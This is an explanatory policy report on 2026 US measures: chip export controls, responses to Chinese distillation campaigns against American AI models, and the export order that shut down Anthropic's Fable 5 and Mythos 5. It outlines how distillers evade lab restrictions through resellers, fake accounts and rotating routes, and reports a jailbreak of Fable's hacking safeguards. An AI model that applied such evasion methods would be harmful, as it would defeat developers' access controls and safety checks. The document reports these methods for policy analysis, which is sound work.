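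On the day of the withdrawal, BIS issued guidance warning that supplying chips to a cloud provider that trains models for Chinese companies was a red flag, a sign that the exporter should look into possible military or weapons uses. This was weaker than the presumption it replaced, because the exporter had to consider only certain uses of the model, not its size.

### Stolen weights need chips

Controls on chips matter to lab security because a thief can't run stolen weights without computing power. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with two terabytes of weights would fit on about 25 of them, or three or four servers. Export controls are unlikely to keep a government from getting that many. Running the model for millions of users, or as thousands of agents searching for security holes around the clock, takes far more chips. Chip controls can therefore limit how extensively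 a thief uses a stolen model, but they can't make the theft pointless.

Export controls on chips have a greater effect on a rival that wants to train its own model, because training takes thousands of chips for months. A country that can't train a frontier model therefore has more reason to steal one from a lab.

As of late 2026, the United States still bars the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, including Nvidia's current Blackwell line. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which is one generation older. Each chip had to pass through the United States for inspection and a 25% duty, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Officials apparently hoped that these sales would slow China's efforts to make its own chips and that the United States would keep its lead. The H200 is less useful than Blackwell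 for training the next frontier model, but it is more than good enough to run a stolen one. The two-terabyte model would fit in the memory of about 15 H200s.

Chinese companies also seem to be using Blackwell chips despite the ban. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group had all used them to develop their latest models. This would not necessarily involve smuggling, because a Chinese company can use such chips without importing them.

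### The gap for rented computing power

A company in Shanghai can rent chips in a Malaysian data center and use them over the internet. BIS had long advised that providing computing power was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. In October 2023 it barred the export of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but it did not say whether this included chips that a Chinese company only rented. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. The think tank IFP estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

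The Remote Access Security Act is meant to close this gap. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it in April 2025, arguing that export controls on physical goods do little if China can use the same goods through the cloud. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could control remote access to an item as well as its shipment. According to BillTrack50, it defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location. BIS could use this power only where the remote access could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie.

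The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, and the Senate sent it to its banking committee, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. It had not become law by mid-November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first.

The administration went ahead without Congress. The November 2026 rule that repealed 4E091 also requires a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if the exporter knows that the center will provide companies based in China, Macau or the other embargoed countries with more computing power than about 760 H100s (12 million on BIS's scale of processing performance). A data center that already has the chips also needs permission if it later takes on such customers, and one that was already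 serving them has 90 days to get a license. BIS exempted systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies. It also now requires a license for any shipment of the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company.

The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese firms. The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 over possible export violations, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly accused Commerce of acting too slowly, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). BIS announced the rule but, unusually, credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it.

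BIS may not have the authority for all of this. WilmerHale points out that BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed a change in the law. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited some of these rentals, which surprised the companies that had relied on its earlier advice. A data center operator that challenged the new rule in court could cite that advice against BIS, so the bill would still be useful.

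WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low." It is low for a company that hopes to train a frontier model but high for anyone running stolen weights, since 760 H100s could hold about thirty copies of the two-terabyte model.

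## Warnings and information sharing against model distillation, 2026

Chip controls limit how much computing power Chinese companies can use. A company can partly make up for the shortage by distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of a better American one. In 2026 the US government responded to distillation mostly with warnings. The White House promised to share intelligence with developers, the State Department alerted foreign governments, and three security agencies published a list of companies they held responsible. The warnings imposed no requirements on American developers and no penalties on the Chinese companies.

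### How a large campaign works

Developers first used distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models that kept much of the original's ability. In the original method, the small model is trained on the probability the large one assigns to every possible next word. An outside customer usually sees only the words the large model outputs, so a rival learns less from each answer and needs more of them.

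The government's fullest public account of distillation is NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). According to the agencies, a Chinese company must first get around the American labs' regional restrictions. It can buy access from gray-market resellers, which the agencies call "transfer stations," go through cloud providers and other middlemen that hide its identity, or buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among its developers. Software spreads the questions over these routes and switches to another when a lab blocks one. The company then checks the quality of the answers, partly to detect whether the lab has started to degrade them, and trains on the good ones. Answers that include the model's written reasoning are especially useful because they teach the steps as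 well as the result.

Even perfect server security doesn't stop distillation, because the lab sells the answers that a rival needs. The lab has to distinguish the rival from its other customers, which it can rarely do from a single prompt. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a request for expert data analysis, which looks harmless until tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

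### The developers complain first

OpenAI began privately raising the problem of distillation after DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, released its R1 model in January 2025. A House committee on China concluded that year that DeepSeek had very likely used "unlawful model distillation techniques" to build R1 from OpenAI's models. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited this conclusion in testimony to the committee.

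On February 12, 2026, OpenAI told the same committee in a memo that the copying had continued and become harder to detect. Accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached OpenAI's models through outside routing services that hid where the requests came from, and the employees had written code to collect answers automatically, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). At about the same time, Google reported a campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

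Anthropic followed on February 23 with much larger numbers. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to three Chinese labs:

| Lab | Exchanges | What it was after | Anthropic's grounds for blaming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Request data that led to specific researchers |
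| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of tools and computers, vision | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of tools | Request data, technical traces, and timing that matched its product plans |

The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could reach without trying to copy anything. DeepSeek, the company politicians mention most, accounted for less than 1% of the total. Its 150,000 exchanges are still not trivial, since DeepSeek reported using about 800,000 examples in one of the last stages of training R1.

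Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model. An ordinary customer might also switch to a better model, but would be unlikely to do so across thousands of supposedly unrelated accounts.

Anthropic described its evidence but did not publish the logs, so outsiders have to take its word for who was behind the accounts. It and OpenAI also have an obvious commercial interest, because they charge for their best models while many Chinese companies give theirs away. Anthropic also supports chip controls, and it argued that distillation makes the controls look less effective than they are because people credit Chinese engineers with progress that came from American models. Still, three competing American companies described similar campaigns, and Anthropic wrote that industry partners had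 seen some of the same actors on their platforms. It is hard to believe that all these reports were mistaken, but it is much less clear how much the copying improved the Chinese models.

Both companies also warned that a distilled model tends to lose the original's safeguards. This is plausible because the rival chooses which answers to train on. But a Chinese lab that trained a model without copying could also leave out safeguards, so the concern applies to any capable model with weak protections.

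### The April memo

On April 23 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, published a memo accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) reports that he described tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaks used to expose proprietary information. Kratsios wrote that the government had its own information about the campaigns, but the public evidence still came from the companies that had complained.

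The memo committed the administration to telling American developers which foreign actors were trying to copy their models and how. The administration also promised to help companies coordinate their defenses, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" against the foreigners responsible, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* sets out. The memo imposed no new duties on developers. The Next Web noted that the administration announced no sanctions or blacklistings with it.

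The offer of intelligence could be very useful, since an agency may know who is paying for an account that merely looks strange to the lab. Uren was unimpressed by the other measures, which he thought resembled those the United States had used with little success during two decades of Chinese intellectual property theft. He also regretted that Kratsios had left out chip controls. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* makes the same criticism and adds that Chinese companies could rent American chips abroad to use what they had copied. Uren suspected that the White House wanted to avoid a quarrel over chips before President Trump's trip to Beijing in May. The November rule on rented chips has since addressed part of the omission.

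### The State Department's cable

The next day, April 24, the State Department sent a cable to American embassies and consulates worldwide. In it, the department told diplomats to raise "concerns over adversaries' extraction and distillation of US AI models" with their host governments and named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, according to The Straits Times' *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged China AI thefts*. The department sent its embassy in Beijing a separate démarche, a formal diplomatic message, to raise with the Chinese government.

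The diplomats were to explain that distilled models do well on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost but don't match the originals' full performance. They were also to warn that the people copying the models deliberately removed security protections and the mechanisms that kept the models "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking." Kratsios had used almost the same words in his memo, as quoted by ASIS International.

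The published passages contain allegations but no evidence, and no specific requests to foreign governments. The department wanted to warn those governments about using such models and to "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up." The warning also served to promote American subscriptions to ministries that might otherwise choose a free Chinese model. DeepSeek released a preview of its next model, V4, the same day.

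Some of the resellers and networks of fake accounts operate outside China, and Just Security argues that the United States can't disrupt them without help from the countries where they are based. A friendly government could act on a request for help against a named reseller, but not on a general warning about Chinese AI.

Congress briefly considered giving the State Department a larger role at the time. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on April 15. His original text would have required the Secretary of State to identify foreign companies that had copied American models. A week later an amendment gave that task to the Secretary of Commerce, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0.

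The bill would give Commerce 180 days to assess who was responsible and would create a public list of attackers. Officials would then vote on adding them to the export blacklist, and the President could freeze their American assets but would not have to. According to an article in Just Security, this discretion is useful because the United States could offer to hold back sanctions if a company stopped copying. That only works if the company expects sanctions otherwise, and the government had so far made little use of such threats.

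In June Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, and distillation became part of the legal argument over the government's export order against Anthropic. In a national security memorandum, Trump also ordered the military and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster and to protect frontier models from Chinese distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

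### Three agencies name six companies

The NSA, CISA and FBI were much more specific in an advisory published on September 8. They accused Alibaba, StepFun, Z.AI and the three companies named in the cable of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this, but did not claim in their summary that it had ordered the campaigns.

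For each company, they described which models it had copied and often what it wanted from them. They said Moonshot, for example, had used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. MiniMax had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software work and had given it hidden instructions to act as though it were a MiniMax product.

The accusations are detailed, but the agencies published little that readers could use to check them, and some of the details look wrong. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had copied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, which DeepSeek kept updating, but mid-2025 would still be too early. Their list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b,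 whose weights OpenAI gives away, so nobody needs a fake account to train on its answers. These apparent errors don't refute the main allegation, but they are awkward for agencies that ask readers to trust unpublished evidence.

The agencies' boldest claim was that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale is weak evidence, because DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, thousands of times more than a few billion tokens of copied answers. The copied answers could still matter a great deal, since developers use small amounts of very good data late in training to teach reasoning and coding. But the agencies offered no comparison between a model trained with the copied answers and one trained without them, which would be needed to show that they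 were the core.

Their criticism of DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million was better supported. They called the figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data. DeepSeek had acknowledged in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. People who quoted it as the full cost of building a frontier model were therefore wrong, whether or not DeepSeek used distillation.

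The agencies asked developers to look for suspicious accounts, change the answers they give to suspected copiers, and share information with other labs and cloud companies. Suspicious signs include round-the-clock use, new subscriptions that hit their limits immediately, and groups of accounts that act together, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

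A developer that suspects an account of copying its model can give correct answers with less of the reasoning, vary their style, or send the account's questions to a weaker model without telling the customer. If the developer has confirmed the copying, the agencies suggest altering the content of the answers. It can also add controlled noise to all the model's output, but this makes the model less accurate for every customer.

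Secret downgrades could also affect honest customers. A business that runs AI agents day and night produces traffic with no idle periods, as copiers do, so it could pay for the best model and unknowingly receive a worse one. The agencies sensibly recommended telling safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, since they might otherwise test the wrong model, but apparently saw no need to tell ordinary customers. Copiers already check the quality of the answers they collect, so they may notice a downgrade before an honest customer does.

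The advisory came out a few weeks before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. Axios reported in September that, after the summit, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents. After a second meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Trump said the two leaders had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails," but he gave no details.

### Denials, and the question of whether it is theft

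China rejected the accusations each time. In April its embassy called the White House's claims "baseless allegations" and "pure slander." In September a spokesperson, Liu Chang, called the advisory a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry" (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai attributed the American campaign to unease about China's progress, especially its open-source models.

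The six companies did not immediately respond when Bloomberg asked them about the advisory. DeepSeek had answered part of the charge a year earlier, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. Its researchers told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though the web pages they trained it on would have included some AI-written text. The denial covers only one model and one kind of copying, and it doesn't address what Anthropic later found in its own traffic.

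A broader defense is that distillation is common. Labs routinely distill their own models, and Kratsios and the three agencies accepted that the technique is legitimate. American companies also learn from each other's models, sometimes without asking. *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (Moon, 2026) reported that Elon Musk has admitted that his company xAI used output from OpenAI's models. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that the labs complaining of theft also face lawsuits from writers, artists and news organizations over the material they trained on.

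Calling distillation "theft" overstates the labs' legal protection. Copyright protects works by human authors, so a lab probably can't claim it in text that its model generated. The labs' terms of service forbid customers to use the models' answers to build competing models, but a lab would normally have to enforce those terms through a contract lawsuit, which is of little use against a company in Beijing that signed up under a false name.

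Trade-secret law is more promising, but also uncertain. The federal statute allows reverse engineering, which includes buying a product and studying it to learn how it works, and a distiller could argue that it did this. But the statute treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, so the fake accounts and disguised locations would count against the distiller. The lab would still have to show that the abilities it sells to the public contain a secret.

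IAPS wants Congress to settle the point by stating in Huizenga's bill that the listed companies have engaged in significant trade-secret theft. This would help the government use its existing sanctions law on stolen trade secrets, which it applied to members of Linwei Ding's network in October. Until a court or Congress decides, the strongest complaint against the Chinese companies is that they allegedly used thousands of false accounts to get around the labs' right to choose their customers.

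### Where companies can share what they know

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (often called CISA 2015, and distinct from the agency CISA) is the main legal protection for companies that share information about attacks. If a company shares technical signs of a cyber threat with the government or another company in the way the act prescribes, nobody can successfully sue it for doing so, and the sharing does not violate antitrust law. The act also exempts what the company gives the government from public-records requests.

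It isn't certain that all of this covers distillation. The act's definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service," and a campaign run through ordinary subscriptions may come close to fitting that description. Jailbreaks and forged identities would probably move it further from it. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that exchange threat intelligence, thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need but that Congress should "absolutely" add distillation, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

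The act may soon lapse. Congress let it expire at the end of September 2025 and has since renewed it only for short periods. The current renewal ends on December 11, 2026, the same day government funding runs out, and in early December Congress had not yet agreed on overall spending levels, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*.

A longer extension has support in both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked it. He wants Congress to add a ban on the government pressuring social media companies over users' posts. The House included an extension through 2035 in its annual defense bill, and 35 business associations have asked Congress to keep it there, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Senate had not begun debating its own version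 of the bill when the associations wrote in November.

The administration proposed a more specialized channel in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center for critical infrastructure, led by the Department of Homeland Security. The center does not appear to have opened by early December 2026. The plan also called for technical standards for high-security data centers used by the military and intelligence agencies. Under the plan, defense, homeland security and intelligence officials, along with CAISI, were to help developers protect their work from hackers and insiders.

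Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House set up in 2026 under Executive Order 14409, is the closest existing program to a system for sharing warnings about distillation. AI developers and infrastructure operators can use it to report software flaws that AI models have found, and the government helps get them fixed, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. It wasn't built to handle distillation campaigns, which mostly use the product as the developer designed it rather than exploit software flaws.

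CISA would be a natural choice to host a sharing center, but it is short of money and staff, and Daniel says it now sends out fewer alerts. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the White House left CISA off its new AI task force. A report in August had instead recommended that the government designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as its lead agency, which would give developers access to a range of federal services, according to Johnson (2026) in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*.

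Developers also share information directly, partly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic says it passes technical indicators to other labs, cloud companies and the authorities. But Bloomberg reported in April that information sharing about distillation remained limited because the companies weren't sure what antitrust law allowed.

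### What a company gains and risks by reporting

A lab that reports a distillation campaign may learn how large it is. If a Chinese company spreads its queries across four American labs, each lab sees only part of the traffic, which may look insignificant. When the labs compare payment details, network addresses and timing, they can recognize the same customer behind different accounts and close those accounts at the same time. The government may be able to identify the company behind them, and a lab's report can also help the government build a case for sanctions against one of the lab's competitors.

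The antitrust risk arises because these labs compete with each other. If they jointly decide whom to refuse as a customer, they could be accused of conspiring to keep a rival out of the market. The Just Security article argues that narrow sharing about attacks would probably survive in court, where judges would weigh its benefits against any harm to competition. But lawyers would have to examine each case, and cautious ones often advise companies to wait. The author's organization, the Law Reform Institute, has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for a joint statement like the one they issued on cybersecurity in 2014, which reassured companies a year before Congress wrote the protection into law.

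Sharing evidence of a distillation campaign can also compromise customers' privacy. The evidence consists of account records and prompts, and a reseller's traffic mixes the copier's prompts with those of unrelated people, so a lab that hands over everything may expose customers who did nothing wrong. It can reduce this risk by sharing technical indicators without the conversations. It also has to be careful about explaining how it caught the copier, because the copier can read public reports too.

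Embarrassment also discourages reporting, because a company that reports an attack admits that its defenses failed. OpenAI kept quiet about its 2023 forum breach. Distillation is easier to admit because it suggests that the company's model is worth copying, which may help explain why developers have been much more open about it than about break-ins.

Trump's AI task force met on November 12 and discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Some lawmakers want to make certain incident reports compulsory. Reporting on distillation remains voluntary. Daniel has not seen existing members of sharing groups change their behavior much while the 2015 act is in doubt. He thinks the uncertainty has mainly deterred companies that had not yet started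 sharing.

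## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, three months before the September advisory on distillation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export law to restrict access to Anthropic's best models, the new Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He ordered the company to get a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere, access to them. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it shut both models down for everyone that evening.

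Officials acted on a report of a jailbreak, which is a safety problem, but they used an export control law. That law had never before restricted access to an AI model.

### From launch to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released both on June 9. Anyone could use Fable, but it came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests about hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a program in which organizations use the model to find and fix flaws in software. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection.

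Some officials already distrusted Anthropic's choice of partners. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that the administration had approved a list of 111 organizations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The *Washington Post* reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

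Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Fable's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

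The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday, June 12. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down. The call cited a "national security threat" but gave no further details, according to the source. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after that deadline. The models were offline by about 10 p.m.

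Lutnick required a license to export the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located," according to Bloomberg's account in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

The order left Americans free to use both models, but it took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both down completely. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. The practical reason is convincing on its own, since even a Glasswing partner whose staff Anthropic could have checked by name probably employs some foreigners.

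### How serious was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the government's side the next day. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he wrote that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials said they believed Amazon and five other companies had unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities through Fable, and blamed the order on Anthropic's casual response. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had ever refused to fix anything.

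Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, described a much more ordinary technique, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic said that Fable had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, that other public models could find them without a jailbreak, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence.

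The company's later account, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), adds that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, and all of them produced the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its own small models, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. An American export order can't keep foreigners from getting this help, because a Chinese model already provides it.

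Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line."

Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the reported results gave attackers nothing new, but they don't show what the same technique would have done on harder targets, where Fable's extra ability might have mattered. Anthropic considered the full version of Fable too dangerous to sell, so an official who had just heard about a way past the safeguards could reasonably have wanted Fable offline until someone checked. But Anthropic wrote that testers had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. It also wrote that researchers at CAISI, which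 is part of the Commerce Department, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." If Anthropic reported CAISI's view correctly, the department's own specialists thought well of the safeguards, even though its secretary had treated the reported way past them as an emergency.

The public evidence therefore favors Anthropic, although most of it comes from Anthropic. Neither side has published Amazon's report. The government has not released any technical evaluation of its own, named the five other companies, or said whether they found the same weakness or different ones.

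In a letter dated June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick twelve questions, including who had evaluated the model, whether other models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). One of the provisions Lutnick had cited requires finding a risk of use by foreign military intelligence, and they asked for the factual basis for that finding. The published parts of his later letters to Anthropic don't give that basis.

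The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. When Lutnick eased it, he wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks." In export control, diversion means that an item reaches someone other than its approved recipient. The term fits the worry about the Korean company better than it fits a jailbreak. Concern about diversion might help explain why the order covered Mythos, which the public couldn't use.

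### The order eased, then lifted

Senior technical staff from Anthropic reached Washington by Sunday, June 14, but by Tuesday the two sides were at an impasse. Officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, but no developer knows how to build those.

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported. The permission covered those organizations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

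The government had released Mythos, the more dangerous version, first, while Fable remained under export control. This makes some sense, because officials could choose who received Mythos but not who signed up for Fable.

Four days later Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored access to Fable on July 1, nineteen days after the shutdown.

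By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and Anthropic passes blocked requests to a weaker model, so some customers with harmless requests get the weaker model's answers.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Commerce acted after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic listed four, some of which continued work it was already doing:

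- It will give government testers early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with the safeguards.
- It will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will help write a voluntary security and testing standard for the industry.

None of these commitments directly requires Anthropic to guard its weights better, though the industry standard might eventually cover that. Anthropic did not say what would happen if it broke a commitment. Lutnick could presumably send another letter, and that possibility gives Anthropic a stronger incentive to comply than most contracts would.

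Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a draft scale for judging jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's account is accurate, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. It might score fairly high on the last two, since anyone can ask a model to fix some code. A shared scale would therefore have settled the June dispute only if both sides had also agreed on how much weight to give each score.

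### The is-informed letter

Lutnick's order was an is-informed letter to a single company. BIS doesn't have to publish these letters, and they take effect immediately. The agency has regularly sent them to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about sales to particular Chinese customers, often before issuing a broader public rule, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains.

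The speed is useful because a company that knew a restriction was coming could rush its shipments out first. The usual letter is also narrow, and might bar a manufacturer from selling a machine to a named factory. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign engineers.

Bloomberg published the letter's text on June 16. Lawyers who wrote earlier had to rely on Anthropic's description and guess at the legal basis. Just Security described the government's power over exports that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction, but Lutnick used a different provision. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote on June 15 that there was "at least a facially plausible legal framework." Opinions after publication were more critical. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground,"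 and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called its legal backing "novel and uncertain."

### The two provisions

Lutnick relied first on 15 C.F.R. 744.22, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It requires a company to get a license to send any item covered by the EAR if the company knows that the item is meant for military intelligence in countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela. BIS can also use an is-informed letter to require a license where it sees an unacceptable risk of such use. The item doesn't have to be on the control list, which helped Lutnick because BIS had promised not to enforce the list's only entry for model weights, 4E091.

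The order is hard to reconcile with the regulation because most foreigners have nothing to do with military intelligence, and most don't come from the listed countries. Harvard Law Review also points out that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

Chinese companies had reached Claude through resellers and thousands of false identities, so a Chinese intelligence service could presumably pass as a customer in Canada. Commerce could fairly cite this as a reason to check identities more carefully, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic had to lock out a Canadian engineer whom it had hired and whose identity it knew. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that an American could still query the model and forward the answers abroad.

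The other provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), comes from the Export Control Reform Act. It lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies, including by "informing a person that a license is required for export" (text from FindLaw), which seems to be what Lutnick did. The power applies only to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)," which sets up a process for several agencies to decide which technologies are essential to national security, with a period for public comment. The House members asked whether Commerce had gone through this process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it. If Commerce had not, this provision gives the order little support.

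### Does access count as an export?

Even if one of the provisions applies, Commerce can require a license only for an export or a similar transfer. A deemed export inside the United States requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. A Fable customer types a request and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights, design or code.

BIS's past positions make this harder for Commerce. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal anything. BIS also treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. Rozenshtein takes the House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act as a sign that export controls did not already cover remote use.

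Commerce's best answer is probably distillation, which Anthropic itself had complained about loudly. If a rival can learn from a model's answers, then selling those answers arguably transfers some of the technology. This argument might justify treating a campaign of millions of queries as a release, but it is much less convincing when someone asks Fable to check a spreadsheet.

Harvard Law Review draws a comparison with how export law treats ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer converts it into object code, which it can run but people can barely read. Showing controlled source code to a foreigner in the United States is a deemed export, but giving them object code is not, even though a skilled engineer can work backward from it to something like the source. If handing over a whole program isn't a deemed export because reverse engineering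 is laborious, then letting someone query a program on Anthropic's servers should hardly be one just because distillation is possible.

This is a strong argument, but it applies only to foreigners inside the United States. The object-code exclusion is part of the definition of a deemed export, so sending object code to another country can still be an export.

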